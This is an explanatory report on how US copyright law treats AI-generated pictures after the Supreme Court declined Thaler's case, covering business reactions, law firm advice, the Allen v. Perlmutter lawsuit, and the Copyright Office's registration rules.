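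His other objection does not depend on who is right about the law. If artists gained a right to control training, he argued, publishers and studios would write contracts that made artists hand it over. The companies would then license the pictures to AI developers and keep the money, and the resulting systems would compete with the artists. As evidence, he cited the record labels' trade association, which responded to Disney and Universal's lawsuit against Midjourney with a statement that opened by calling for "partnerships" with AI companies. This suggested to him that large rights holders want to be paid for AI and have no plans to prevent it. He would prefer a law that let unions negotiate with all the employers in an industry at once, as the screenwriters did.

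This is a serious warning for artists who work for a few large companies. Illustrators and photographers who keep the copyright in their pictures and license them to many small clients have less to fear, because no single client can demand everything. A right to payment for AI training could still be worth having for them.

McLennan doubted that any form of copyright could do what artists want from it. He wrote that copyright suited a world in which making copies was the expensive part, so controlling copying gave creators leverage. He argued that when AI can produce a competent illustration for almost nothing, the exclusive right to copy one is not worth much. A human illustrator can own every right in a drawing and still lose the commission to an AI picture that nobody owns. He expected buyers to pay more for proof that a person had made something, but thought the Court's refusal to hear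 the case did nothing to help artists get that higher price.

McLennan and Doctorow agree about the most valuable work. McLennan warned that a company doesn't own a franchise if a machine made its lead character, because anyone can download and sell the file. His doubts apply more to ordinary commissions, where the client wants one decent picture quickly and doesn't plan to stop others from using it.

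## How did companies that use AI pictures respond?

Few companies that use AI pictures commented publicly on the Court's refusal. Most of the business response came from people who advise them, such as production consultants, law firms, recruiters and trade journalists. A search found no company that announced a new policy on AI pictures because of the denial. Several industries already had rules on AI by March 2026, usually because they feared lawsuits or angry customers, or were following the Copyright Office's earlier guidance.

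### Advertising and marketing

The most detailed response came from BBS Worldwide, a consultancy that advises advertisers on ad production. It published two articles after the denial, each drawing on an interview with a lawyer. In *Who Owns Your AI Advertising Mistakes?*, Chris Mammen of the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson points out that advertisers have traditionally been able to protect their campaign images and the look of their brand, but may lose that protection when AI generates the pictures. He expects courts and regulators to take three to five years to settle the main legal questions about AI in advertising.

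In the second article, *Can You Protect Your AI-Generated Campaign Assets?*, BBS thinks an agency's bill should reflect its use of AI, because the advertiser may be paying normal production rates for pictures it cannot own. That assumes the advertiser knows the agency used AI, but BBS notes that employees and agencies sometimes hide this because they think admitting it would make their work look less credible. The consultancy wrote an AI policy for its own staff in early 2026, but does not connect it with the Court's decision.

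Social Media Today, a trade site for marketers, responded by reminding brands that they do not own characters or style elements that AI generates for them. If a company builds a series of posts around an AI-generated character, anyone else can reuse that character. The warning about style adds little, because copyright doesn't protect a style even when a person invents it. The site expects the law to change eventually, once AI pictures are common enough to make a change necessary.

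On 9 March, the German advertising magazine W&V published a more philosophical response, *Warum KI niemals träumt* (2026), or "Why AI never dreams", by Max Anzile, who runs a group of digital agencies. He wrote that the decision looks like a legal formality but reveals a comforting truth, that real creativity is inseparable from human life and its shortcomings. He also wrote that the judges gave a terse explanation, but the Supreme Court gave none. Anzile's group includes an AI agency, and the magazine illustrated his article with a picture it labelled as AI-generated, so his praise for human creativity was not an argument against using AI pictures. The American decision also does not determine what German agencies can own.

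Advertising trade bodies had mostly been working on when to tell the public that an ad contains AI material, rather than on copyright. Two published guidance before the denial. IAB (2026), the American trade association for digital advertising, released a disclosure framework on 15 January, and the British Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) followed in February. Frankfurt Kurnit's *ICC Releases Guidance About The Use Of AI In Advertising* (2026) reported that the International Chamber of Commerce released guidance in March on applying its advertising code to AI. The World Federation of Advertisers' *Global brands call for clearer consensus on AI labelling as usage accelerates* reported that 91% of respondents to the federation's survey wanted a label on an ad with an artificial person in a central role, while only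 4% wanted one for a decorative background.

The Association of National Advertisers (ANA) did address ownership, in its standard clauses for contracts between advertisers and agencies. The clauses give the client the copyright in AI-generated work if the law protects that work at all, according to AdExchanger's *Inside The ANA’s New Legal Gen AI Template For Advertisers And Agencies*, an undated article that appears to be older than the denial. The ANA said it would probably update the clauses only after "significant legal changes", so the denial, which left the law the same, gave it no reason to. The 4As, the agencies' trade body, calls ownership of AI content a significant concern on its *Intellectual Property* page. The policy news on that page includes the White House's AI plan of 20 March but not the Court's decision.

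### Do companies need to own their pictures?

Some business writers treated unowned pictures as a threat to a company's brand and even its value, while others thought they were fine for short-lived marketing. Roch Glowacki, a lawyer at Lewis Silkin who spoke to BBS, thinks it depends on how long the company plans to use the picture.

Glowacki described a startup that had generated its logo with an AI tool and had not registered it as a trademark. When a competitor copied the logo, Lewis Silkin could not build a viable claim against the competitor. This is the most concrete example of harm in the business response, but the missing copyright was only part of the problem, because a registered trademark might also have let the startup stop the copying. BBS does not give the country or the date, so the case may not have been about American law.

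BBS contrasts this with an ad by Kalshi, which runs a market for betting on future events. Kalshi made the ad entirely with Google's video generator Veo 3, in two days for about $2,000, and showed it during an NBA Finals game in June 2025. The ad went viral. BBS makes the sensible guess that Kalshi "almost certainly did not care" whether people reused clips, because it wanted as many people as possible to see them.

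Two days after the denial, the law firm Debevoise gave similar advice, though it didn't mention the denial. Its *Practical Considerations for Managing IP Risk in AI-Generated Content* (2026) says that AI-generated content may suit backgrounds and other low-value or short-lived uses, but that relying on it is riskier for national campaigns, flagship brand materials and anything else the company needs to keep competitors from using.

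This is a good rule, but it requires a company to guess which pictures will matter. A character generated for a single post may become popular enough that the company wants to put it on packaging. Competitors can use the original picture, and the company may own only what its staff add later.

AI Secrets had already raised a concern about value, and the staffing firm Mondo added one about originality. In *The Supreme Court Just Drew a Line on AI Art*, Mondo argued that companies using the same image generators may end up with pictures that look alike, which weakens their brands. But that risk would exist even if the pictures had copyright. Mondo is also paid to find creative staff for companies, so it benefits if they decide they need more people.

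The most enthusiastic case for unowned pictures appeared on local newspapers' websites on 19 June. In *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned*, Webber (2026) told marketers that the lack of ownership was good news. The Star-Herald labelled the article "provided content", so it was promotional material and not the work of its newsroom. The version in the Montana Standard recommends public-domain image libraries, naming StockCake, on the grounds that a company using a picture with no owner has no copyright to defend and that no creator can complain later.

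Webber is right that a marketer can use an AI-generated picture without owning it. But if pictures made wholly by AI have no copyright, that applies equally to pictures the marketer generates and pictures from a library. An artist can still complain about a picture labeled public domain if it closely resembles their work, and Debevoise warned that a company can face an infringement claim even if the resemblance is accidental. The article also doesn't mention the main drawback for a brand, which is that its competitors can use the same image.

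### Book publishing

On 3 March, almost immediately after the Court's refusal, AI Apps for Authors advised self-publishing authors who design covers with AI to keep records of their prompts, the choices they made and any editing they did by hand.

The best-known AI dispute involving a large publisher in March 2026 was over the text of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Hachette had published in Britain in November 2025 and planned to release in the United States. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) describes Hachette as having an extensive policy that bars authors and other creators from most uses of AI. In response to the dispute, Risk Management Magazine's *Recent Publishing Controversy Highlights Companies' Need for AI Use Policies* advised publishers to define "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated" in writing, so that staff, agents and authors would use the terms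 the same way. Publishers could also apply those definitions to book covers.

Publishers had reasons to be careful with AI covers long before the Court's decision. Publishers Weekly's *Tor Books Imprint Bramble Criticized for Use of AI-Generated Art* (2024) reports that one reader's video about the cover of *Gothikana* drew more than 300,000 views. The reader feared that publishers who accepted AI covers would replace editors next. Tor had faced similar criticism in November 2022 over the cover of Christopher Paolini's *Fractal Noise*. These readers objected to any use of AI, so they would probably have been just as angry if Tor had owned the copyright.

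One publisher's experience with authors shows how hard it is to enforce a ban on AI images. In *Who Made This?*, Warner describes using a handbook, a video and a slide to ask authors not to respond to cover designs with AI-generated images. One author did it anyway, and Warner was not sure at first whether AI had made the picture. That mattered because the publisher would have had to pay and credit an illustrator who had drawn it.

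### Games

Take-Two Interactive, which owns the studio behind *Grand Theft Auto*, was worried about copyright before the denial. "If you create intellectual property with AI, it's not protectable," its chief executive, Strauss Zelnick, said in an October 2025 interview, according to BANG Premier's *GTA VI couldn’t be made by AI, Take-Two boss Strauss Zelnick says*. He added that the need to protect the company's own work and respect other people's rights limited how it could use AI.

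Zelnick's statement was a little too broad because it left out AI-assisted work, but it explains why a company whose income depends on a few famous games would be careful. Parreno (2026) reported in *Take-Two And Rockstar Are Using Gen AI As Tools*, in early February 2026 and still before the denial, that generative AI had "zero part" in *Grand Theft Auto VI*, although Take-Two was using it elsewhere to save time and money. Zelnick said at a Semafor event, later reported by TweakTown, that AI would not replace artists. The report gives creative quality as the reason and does not mention Thaler's case.

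Game companies also faced other pressures before the denial. By July 2025, the online games store Steam had begun requiring developers to disclose how they used AI, according to Clyde & Co's *AI generated content in gaming* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026), published five days before the Court acted, described PC gamers as "obstinately hostile" to AI.

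Game studios kept using AI. In a July article, *Game development AI*, the lawyer Kautz (2026) reports that studios were using it for concept art and dialogue, and that independent developers increasingly saw it as a way to cut costs. Concept art is one of the safer uses, because studios often make it to plan a game and then have artists produce the pictures that players see. A studio may not mind having no copyright in a sketch if its staff made the final character themselves.

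### Film and television

No Film School's *The Supreme Court Just Ruled on AI Art* (2026), published the day after the denial, called the news great for filmmakers but mostly discussed the risks. It warned that if a filmmaker generates a lead character with too little human involvement, a rival studio could put that character in its own film. It said a company like Disney would probably be safe using its own AI on its own characters. That is plausible for the characters themselves, since Disney already owns their copyright, but the AI-generated parts of a new picture would still lack protection.

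The site also reported that major insurers were starting to exclude AI-generated content from their policies, which could make a film impossible to distribute. It named no insurer and gave no source, so producers should treat this as a rumour until they check their own policies. BBS raised a milder concern about advertising, pointing out that many agencies have insurance designed for data breaches, which may not cover damage to a brand from an AI-generated picture.

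Film studios were already cautious about using AI before the Supreme Court's refusal. Sherwood News' *The US Copyright Office says AI-generated material can be copyrighted if*, an article about the Office's January 2025 report, said that studios were holding back partly because of doubts about copyright, along with the performance of the tools and agreements with workers. It would therefore be hard to attribute a studio's caution in 2026 to the Court unless the studio said so.

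### Photography and stock libraries

*Supreme Court Kills AI Copyright Case*, on the site PhotoWorkout, told photographers to keep using AI to reduce noise, replace skies and extend backgrounds, to record their creative decisions, and to name themselves as authors. That is reasonable advice for a photograph that someone took and then edited, but it won't help with a picture that AI generated from scratch.

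Stock libraries have more at stake because they make money by licensing pictures. A search found no statements about the denial from Adobe, Getty Images or Shutterstock. It did not cover Midjourney, OpenAI or Google. Companies that sell access to image generators have little reason to draw attention to the problem.

### What did law firms tell their clients?

The most common advice was to keep records. Reed Smith told clients to save their prompts, successive versions, selections and edits, and to add steps where a person both checks quality and makes creative decisions. Morgan Lewis advised companies to name a human author in every application and to write internal rules on ownership and record-keeping.

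Records help only if they show work that copyright law recognises. The Copyright Office does not treat prompts alone as authorship, so a large file of prompts for an unedited picture might only show that the company has no claim. AI Apps for Authors was too optimistic when it suggested that a paper trail of prompts and choices "demonstrates human authorship". Debevoise more usefully suggested starting with a photograph or illustration that a person made and using AI to adapt it. The company can then keep its rights in the original even if it has none in the AI's changes.

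Law firms also advised clients to be open about AI when they register a work. Reed Smith told them to separate the human and AI-generated parts clearly. *Can AI Author Copyrightable Work?* (Greenberg and Ganir, 2026) added that an applicant's description of AI's role will influence how the Copyright Office assesses the work, with Thaler's own application as the extreme example. BBS warned that hiding AI use from a client is also risky, because metadata and software logs often reveal it, and being found out during a lawsuit can do more damage than the use itself.

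The firms were less consistent about other countries. Reed Smith told clients that the British rule on computer-generated works can cover AI-generated ones. Glowacki told BBS that lawyers increasingly doubt whether the rule covers someone who prompts an AI tool, and that no court has tested it. A company that runs the same ad in the US and Britain would be safer not counting on British copyright protection.

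Law firms sell this kind of advice, and Morgan Lewis ended its article by offering to review clients' contracts and policies. That does not make the advice wrong, but little of it was new. After the Copyright Office's January 2025 report, Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material* explained the Office's position on prompts. By mid-2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *What Gen AI Court Rulings Mean for Content Owners and Creators*, careful companies were already requiring substantial human involvement in AI material to support their ownership claims. In September 2026, Venable's *AI for Marketing and Brands* was still telling marketers to treat AI output as an early step, not a finished product.

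### Did companies change what they do?

No survey appears to measure whether the denial changed how companies use AI pictures. The closest evidence is a survey of marketers published in August (Social Media Examiner, 2026). It found that 84% had increased their use of AI over the past year, only 3% had cut back, and 73% used AI every day.

These figures make a general drop in AI use unlikely, but they are weak evidence about AI pictures. The survey covered all uses of AI at work, so a marketer who stopped generating logos and started drafting emails with a chatbot could still report an increase. Most of the year in question also came before the denial. And the respondents came from Social Media Examiner's own community, who may be keener on new marketing tools than other marketers.

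A bigger change in company policy seems to have started before the Supreme Court's refusal. Skyword, which sells AI software for marketing, surveyed more than 200 marketers in 2024 and found that nearly 40% worked for companies that had banned generative AI for making content. Of those, 73% gave legal and security concerns as the main reason. Skyword's *How Marketing Leaders Are Using GenAI for Content Creation in 2026* says that many companies have since replaced their bans with rules on human oversight and ownership. It says the Copyright Office's January 2025 guidance made it safer to adapt existing human work than to generate something new, and it doesn't mention the Supreme Court. However, it gives no figure for how many companies dropped their bans, and Skyword has a commercial interest in this account because it sells a product that adapts existing work.

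## Can hundreds of prompts make someone the author of a picture?

Thaler's case left open how much a person has to contribute to an AI picture to be its author. After the denial, many commentators turned to *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a lawsuit in the federal trial court in Colorado by an artist who had spent days refining his prompts. The law firm Faegre Drinker's 28 May post, *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), suggests the case may offer some guidance on when people can own what they generate with AI. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) expects the ruling to be the first to deal directly with how much creative direction a person has to give.

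### How Jason Allen made the picture

In 2022, Jason Allen made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with Midjourney, which turns written prompts into images. The picture shows Victorian performers on a stage, looking towards what The TMCA's *Testing the Limits of Copyright Protection for A.I.-Generated Art* calls an otherworldly portal. It won first place in the digital art competition at that year's Colorado State Fair.

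The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a government brief based on what Allen had told the Office, gives the most detailed account of how he made the picture. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney produced four images each time, or roughly 2,500 in total. He then used a "variations" feature, which generates four more images similar in style and composition to a chosen one, and accepted one of the results. He enlarged it in Midjourney, fixed flaws and cosmetic details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI. Allen says the work took more than 100 hours, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

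Allen has never shown the Office his prompts. He compared disclosing them to "explaining a magic trick", which seems less impressive once people know how it works. Instead, he described the kinds of details they covered, including the subject, type of scene, tone, colours, composition, style or era, and how lifelike the image should be.

### The refusals and the lawsuit

Allen applied to register the picture on 21 September 2022 and named himself as its only author. Romano Law writes that he acknowledged using Midjourney when he applied, but the government says the application did not mention AI. It says the Office learned that he had used Midjourney because the picture had attracted national media attention, and an examiner then asked Allen how he had made it.

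The examiner agreed that Allen's later edits had added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering the picture if he disclaimed the AI-generated material. Allen, who wanted copyright in the whole picture, called the disclaimer requirement "troubling" and declined.

The Office refused the application on 13 December 2022 and turned down Allen's requests for reconsideration on 6 June and 5 September 2023, according to a timeline by the law firm McBrayer. He sued on 26 September 2024, asking the court in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (Allen, 2024) to declare that the picture could be registered.

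On 25 August 2025 he moved for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. The government responded with its own motion on 16 January 2026, so both sides had made their main arguments before the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case.

McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending in late May, and Romano Law treated it as undecided on 7 July. A search found no ruling by early December 2026.

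### One prompt, two pictures

The government's main argument is that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney produced the expression. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but anyone can use the idea itself. For example, a painter can own the copyright in a painting of a stage with a portal behind it, but cannot stop other people from painting stages and portals.

The government illustrated this with four images that Midjourney generated from the prompt "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy". All four show a white bunny and a rainbow, which is the idea. The bunny itself, its pose, the angle, the floor, the lighting and the pattern of the rainbow differ between any two images, and those details are the expression. Because the prompt was the same, the differences cannot have come from the person who wrote it.

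Midjourney didn't reliably produce what the prompt did specify, either. Several of the bunnies have high ears, one is missing an ear, and at least one looks unhappy. In another example from the government, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade of green and eye colour.

The Office used the same reasoning in January 2025 when it found in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts alone are not enough for authorship (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025). According to Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says*, the Office reached this finding because image generators add things the user did not ask for, leave out things the user did, and give different results for the same prompt. The Office described prompts as instructions that convey ideas.

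Courts have drawn a similar line when one person gives instructions to another. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, an appeals court held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the software. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, another court reached the same result for a builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. But in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a court held that a man who told a printer in detail how to combine a set of maps could be the author of the result, because the printer only had to transcribe what the man had already worked out.

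So people can be authors of things they did not make with their own hands, as long as they leave little for anyone else to decide. A good test is whether two competent assistants with the same instructions would produce nearly the same picture. Two assistants given the bunny prompt would clearly produce noticeably different pictures.

The bunny prompt is only ten words long, though. It shows that a short prompt leaves almost everything open, but a page of instructions on where each figure stands and what each one wears would leave much less open. The government replied that any written description of a complex picture omits important elements. It quoted guidance in which Midjourney recommends short, simple sentences and warns that "anything you leave out will be randomized". That is good evidence about the version of Midjourney Allen used, but not about every image generator.

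In *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025), a Canadian lawyer criticises the Office for saying categorically that prompting cannot produce content with enough human authorship. He has a point, because the Office also says it judges human contributions case by case. If enough detail can make the map compiler an author, it is hard to see why enough detail in a prompt never could.

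Allen is in a weak position to make this argument because he kept his prompts secret. If they were unusually precise, they would be his best evidence, but he probably cannot submit them now because a judge reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the material the agency had.

### Is choosing a picture the same as making it?

Allen and his supporters rely heavily on the number of prompts. The professors who backed Thaler told the Supreme Court that Allen's 600 prompts demonstrated creative control, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025). But American copyright law does not reward effort, as Doctorow pointed out with his example of the telephone directory, so the 624 attempts matter only if they gave Allen control over what the picture looks like.

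The government argued that hundreds of prompts count against authorship, since people who have to keep trying until they get an acceptable image do not determine what the system generates. This goes too far, because making many attempts can reflect either poor control or high standards. A photographer may take hundreds of frames to get one good portrait, and people still regard the photographer as its author.

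A dispute over an internet character shows why counting prompts doesn't help much in deciding authorship. Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden figure with a baseball bat, is one of the AI-generated memes called "Italian brainrot". WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) reports that the character's creator made it in 15 minutes with seven prompts. Steven Stein, a lawyer for the company that represents the creator, argued that a drawing he made in 30 seconds could have copyright too. It could, but he would have drawn every line himself. Mark McKenna, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks an AI picture will get copyright one day but would not predict how many prompts it would take.

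Allen's claim depends more on his choices than on his effort. He says his prompts were deliberate steps towards an image he had in mind, according to The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*. But the Office compared revising prompts to "re-rolling the dice", because the user gets more images to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. The Office also rejected "authorship by adoption", the theory that users become authors by accepting an image as their own.

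To support the idea of adoption, Allen cited *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings. The judges remarked that if a clap of thunder startled a copyist into making an accidental change, the copyist could adopt the change and copyright it. The government answered that the remark concerns people's own accidents, not someone adopting expression that came from elsewhere. The copyist did make the mark, even if by mistake. Allen also weakened his argument by conceding in his motion that picking out one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

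The government is right that merely choosing a picture does not make someone its author. Otherwise, a customer who browsed 2,500 images in a stock library and picked one would be its author.

The government's favourite comparison, in which Allen is like an art collector who commissions a painting, is weaker. The collector gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one, but the artist is still the author. Nobody else claims to be the author of Allen's image, however, so refusing him copyright does not protect another person's rights. The Chicago garden case is a better comparison for the government because it involved no rival author. The court held that works which owe their form to nature cannot have copyright, even though a person had planted the garden.

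The "variations" feature is the best evidence that Allen did more than choose a finished image. The U.S. Copyright Office told the judge that nothing in the record showed that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that at each stage he could only accept or reject a whole image. But in the same brief, the Office describes how a user can choose an image and have Midjourney generate others like it, so the user's choice does affect the next images. This is still fairly loose control, since Midjourney produced the new details as well as the old ones. The Office also doesn't say how many times Allen used the feature, so it is hard to tell how much it shaped the final picture.

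### Is Midjourney like a camera?

Allen's best-known argument is that Midjourney is a tool like a camera. He relies on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph of the playwright Oscar Wilde. The photographer, Napoleon Sarony, held the copyright, and a lithography company had copied the picture. As Bomboy recounts, the company argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no human author.

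The justices ruled for Sarony. They relied on findings that he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, arranged the lighting, and drawn out Wilde's expression. The photograph could have copyright because it reflected Sarony's creative decisions.

Allen argued that someone can use a machine and still be an author, and that an author does not have to physically make the work. The government agreed with both points but denied that his prompts were equivalent to what Sarony did in the studio.

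Allen told the Office that his prompts dealt with composition, colour, tone and style. Sarony had to think about most of those things too, but his decisions determined much more of the picture. The drapery he hung behind Wilde was the one that appeared in the photograph. When Allen asked for a certain style or era, a huge number of costumes would have satisfied the request, and Midjourney generated the ones in the picture. The government noted that Allen did not claim to have specified the number of people, the types or colours of their dresses, the contents of the background or the position of the lights.

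Allen also cited a law review article claiming that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. If that is true, Sarony directed other people much as Allen says he directed Midjourney. The government called this irrelevant because the Supreme Court did not consider it. That is right as a matter of precedent, since the justices credited Sarony with arranging the scene himself. But Allen still has a reasonable historical point, because Sarony may have had less personal control over the photograph than the justices assumed.

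Allen's argument about luck is harder to answer. He writes that "luck-based creation has a long history of protectability". He accuses the Office of a double standard, in which photographers get copyright in pictures made partly by chance while people who use AI have to show precise control.

The Office had already considered a similar objection in its 2025 report. It reasoned that a photographer is still mainly responsible for a picture when something unexpected enters the frame. It accepted that "some element of randomness does not eliminate authorship" and said that authorship depends on the degree of human control, not on whether the person could predict the result. The government took the same view in Allen's case, saying that randomness did not disqualify his picture but showed how much of the expression came from Midjourney.

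This is a sensible distinction, but the Office does not require much control from photographers. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes an example from the Office's practice manual in which ten members of a photography club photograph the Washington Monument on the same afternoon. Some of the pictures are remarkably similar, but the Office would register all ten. None of the photographers designed the monument or controlled the weather, and a phone camera could have set the focus and exposure for them.

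Still, each photographer chose where to stand, where to point the camera and when to take the picture, and the photograph records those choices directly. Allen could ask for a composition, but he couldn't know which one he would get until he saw the image.

Allen's other problem is that a photographer's copyright does not cover everything in the photograph. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, which Allen himself cited, a photographer had taken a picture of a man carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church. The appeals court held that the copyright did not extend to their pose, their clothes, the things they were carrying or the church against a blue sky. Allen is asking for copyright in the whole picture, but even a judge who fully accepted the camera comparison might give it to him only in the features he had determined.

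### Would newer image tools change the answer?

The Office limited its finding on prompts to the technology generally available in January 2025. Soon afterwards, developers released image models that let users edit a picture by describing the changes in ordinary English. The government mentioned these models in a footnote to its 2026 brief, but only to say that Allen's case does not concern them.

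Someone using such a tool can ask it to move a lamp to the left, then change the colour of a dress, then remove a figure from the background. If the tool works well, each change stays in place while the user makes the next, so the final picture reflects a series of decisions. Describing this as re-rolling the dice would be unfair. The bunny example would also be less convincing, because two attempts at the same small edit should look much more alike than two pictures generated from scratch.

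This doesn't necessarily make the user the author of everything in the picture. A request for a blue dress still leaves the shade, the folds and how the light falls on the fabric to the model. A request to add a window with a view leaves nearly all the details to it. A person who generates a picture and then gives ten editing instructions might have a claim to some of those changes, but the instructions don't strengthen their claim to the rest of the picture.

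Newer tools therefore weaken the 2025 finding as a general rule about prompts, but they don't undermine the reasoning behind it. If control is what matters, as the Office says, a user with more control should have a better claim. The Illusion of More, a blog that generally supports stronger copyright, expects courts to keep deciding these questions case by case even if some apps give users greater control.

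### What the Colorado court could decide

The judge, William J. Martinez, could rule on Allen's picture without saying much about prompts in general. Allen argues that at least some of the picture reflects his creative decisions. The Office already accepts that his edits do. It refused registration because the picture also contained a substantial amount of material that he did not create and would not disclaim. Even if Martinez found that the prompts made Allen the author of a few features of the Midjourney image, he could still uphold the refusal because of the rest of the image.

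Martinez also has to decide how far to defer to the Office. Allen sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges have had to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's reading, but they still give agencies a lot of leeway on findings of fact. The government says the Office applied a settled legal standard to the facts, which would make its decision harder to overturn. Allen says the Office invented a new standard, which would be a legal question for Martinez to decide without deferring to the Office.

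If Allen wins, he may not get a registration straight away. The government argues that the court could only send the application back for the Office to reconsider. IP & Media Law Updates also writes that a victory might only require the Office to look more closely at the facts, but that this could still help artists who use AI as part of a deliberate creative process.

Another case may give a court better facts. On 8 May 2026, Ankit Sahni sued in California over a picture that the Office had repeatedly refused to register. Unlike Allen, Sahni began with his own photograph, of a sunset over a building, and used AI software to render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. He argues that the Office applied a blanket rule without considering what he had contributed.

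## Which human contributions does the Copyright Office accept?

Allen and Sahni want courts to overrule the Copyright Office, but most applicants have to follow its current rules. In its January 2025 report, the Office accepted three kinds of human contribution to a picture made with AI. People can give the AI their own drawing or photograph that stays visible in the output, creatively change the output, or creatively select and arrange material that includes AI-generated parts. In each case, copyright covers only what the person contributed.

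### A drawing that stays visible

Many image generators accept pictures as well as written prompts. If an artist uploads a line drawing and the AI adds colour and shading, the output may still contain the artist's lines. According to Privacy World's *Copyright Office Copyrighting AI Generated Works Requires Sufficient Human Control* (2025), the Copyright Office considers the artist the author of "at least that portion of the output".

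The Office's example is *Rose Enigma*, by Kris Kashtanova, who also made *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kashtanova drew an illustration by hand and gave it to an image generator with text prompts. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) reports that the application disclaimed the AI's contribution, including the realistic, three-dimensional look of the nose, lips and rosebuds, and the lighting and shadows in the background. The Office registered the picture, but only for the "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that a viewer can clearly see and separate from the rest.

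According to the Copyright Alliance, the Office treated a drawing differently from a prompt because it was persuaded that people who start from their own work can foresee a limited range of results, while a prompt applies to "an unknown starting point". The government's bunny pictures shared little more than an idea, but two pictures generated from the same drawing should share its outlines.

If the AI changes a drawing so much that none of the artist's lines remain, the artist still has copyright in the drawing but probably not in any part of the output.

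### Changes to the output

Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), copyright can also cover changes an artist makes by hand to an AI-generated picture, if they are creative enough to meet the normal standard for a new version of an existing work. Allen turned down the chance to register on this basis, so his case doesn't show exactly what the registration would have covered.

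In the 2023 public webinar *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, U.S. Copyright Office officials said that changes as small as sharpening an image or turning its background from green to blue would not normally earn copyright, whoever made them, but painting a new figure into the scene should be enough.

The tool used to edit a picture also matters. Under the guidance, a person who edits a picture in Photoshop is still the author of the result, but edits made with Photoshop's AI features have to pass the same test as any other AI output. An artist who paints a house over a tree has made a creative change, but if the artist marks the tree and asks the software to replace it with a house, the AI has made most of the new expression.

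### Selection and arrangement

American law lets a person copyright a creative combination of things they don't own. For example, an editor who chooses and orders old poems for an anthology can own the copyright in the selection, even though anyone can reprint the poems. The alphabetical listings in the telephone directory case didn't qualify for copyright because their arrangement lacked creativity.

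The Office granted Kashtanova copyright in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* for writing the story and arranging it with the Midjourney images on the pages. The first registration covered the whole book, but the Office began asking questions about it after Kashtanova announced on social media that the AI artwork had been registered.

In February 2023, the Copyright Office decided to cancel Kashtanova's registration for *Zarya of the Dawn* and issue a narrower one. The new registration covers the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text and the AI-generated artwork, according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*. Anyone can therefore copy a single image from the book, but someone who reprints whole pages would be copying Kashtanova's words and probably the arrangement.

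The Office later applied the same principle within a single picture. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* to find out what the Office would accept. The picture shows a stained-glass face with a third eye in the forehead. Keirsey started with an AI-generated image and changed it by inpainting, in which the user marks part of a picture and the AI regenerates that part. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports roughly 35 AI edits.

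The Office refused the application in August 2024 but registered the picture on 30 January 2025 (Patry, 2025, *Cheese and AI*). IP Law Group's *A Landmark Ruling U.S. Copyright Office Grants Protection to AI Assisted Artwork* says the Office changed its mind after it saw a video of Keirsey at work. In its announcement, Invoke (2025) says it claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, but not the individual parts.

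Keirsey's picture may have been the first single picture the Office registered in which AI had generated every piece. PetaPixel's headline, which calls it the first AI image to get copyright protection, is misleading because the Office had already registered *Rose Enigma*, and nobody owns the separate AI-generated pieces of Keirsey's picture.

The registration lists Invoke as the author because Keirsey made the picture as its employee (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *AI generated image received copyright registration based on selection coordination and arrangement*, 2025). Unlike Thaler, Invoke had a human employee whose rights it could claim.

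Patry seemed unimpressed by how little the picture had changed, and noted that the edits took only 10 minutes. The small change matters, though the time should not. If most of the composition existed before Keirsey started editing, the AI produced it, and his copyright covers little more than how he combined the new parts with it. The *Harvard* journal article *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) points out that the registration partly served as an advertisement for Invoke, whose software Keirsey had used.

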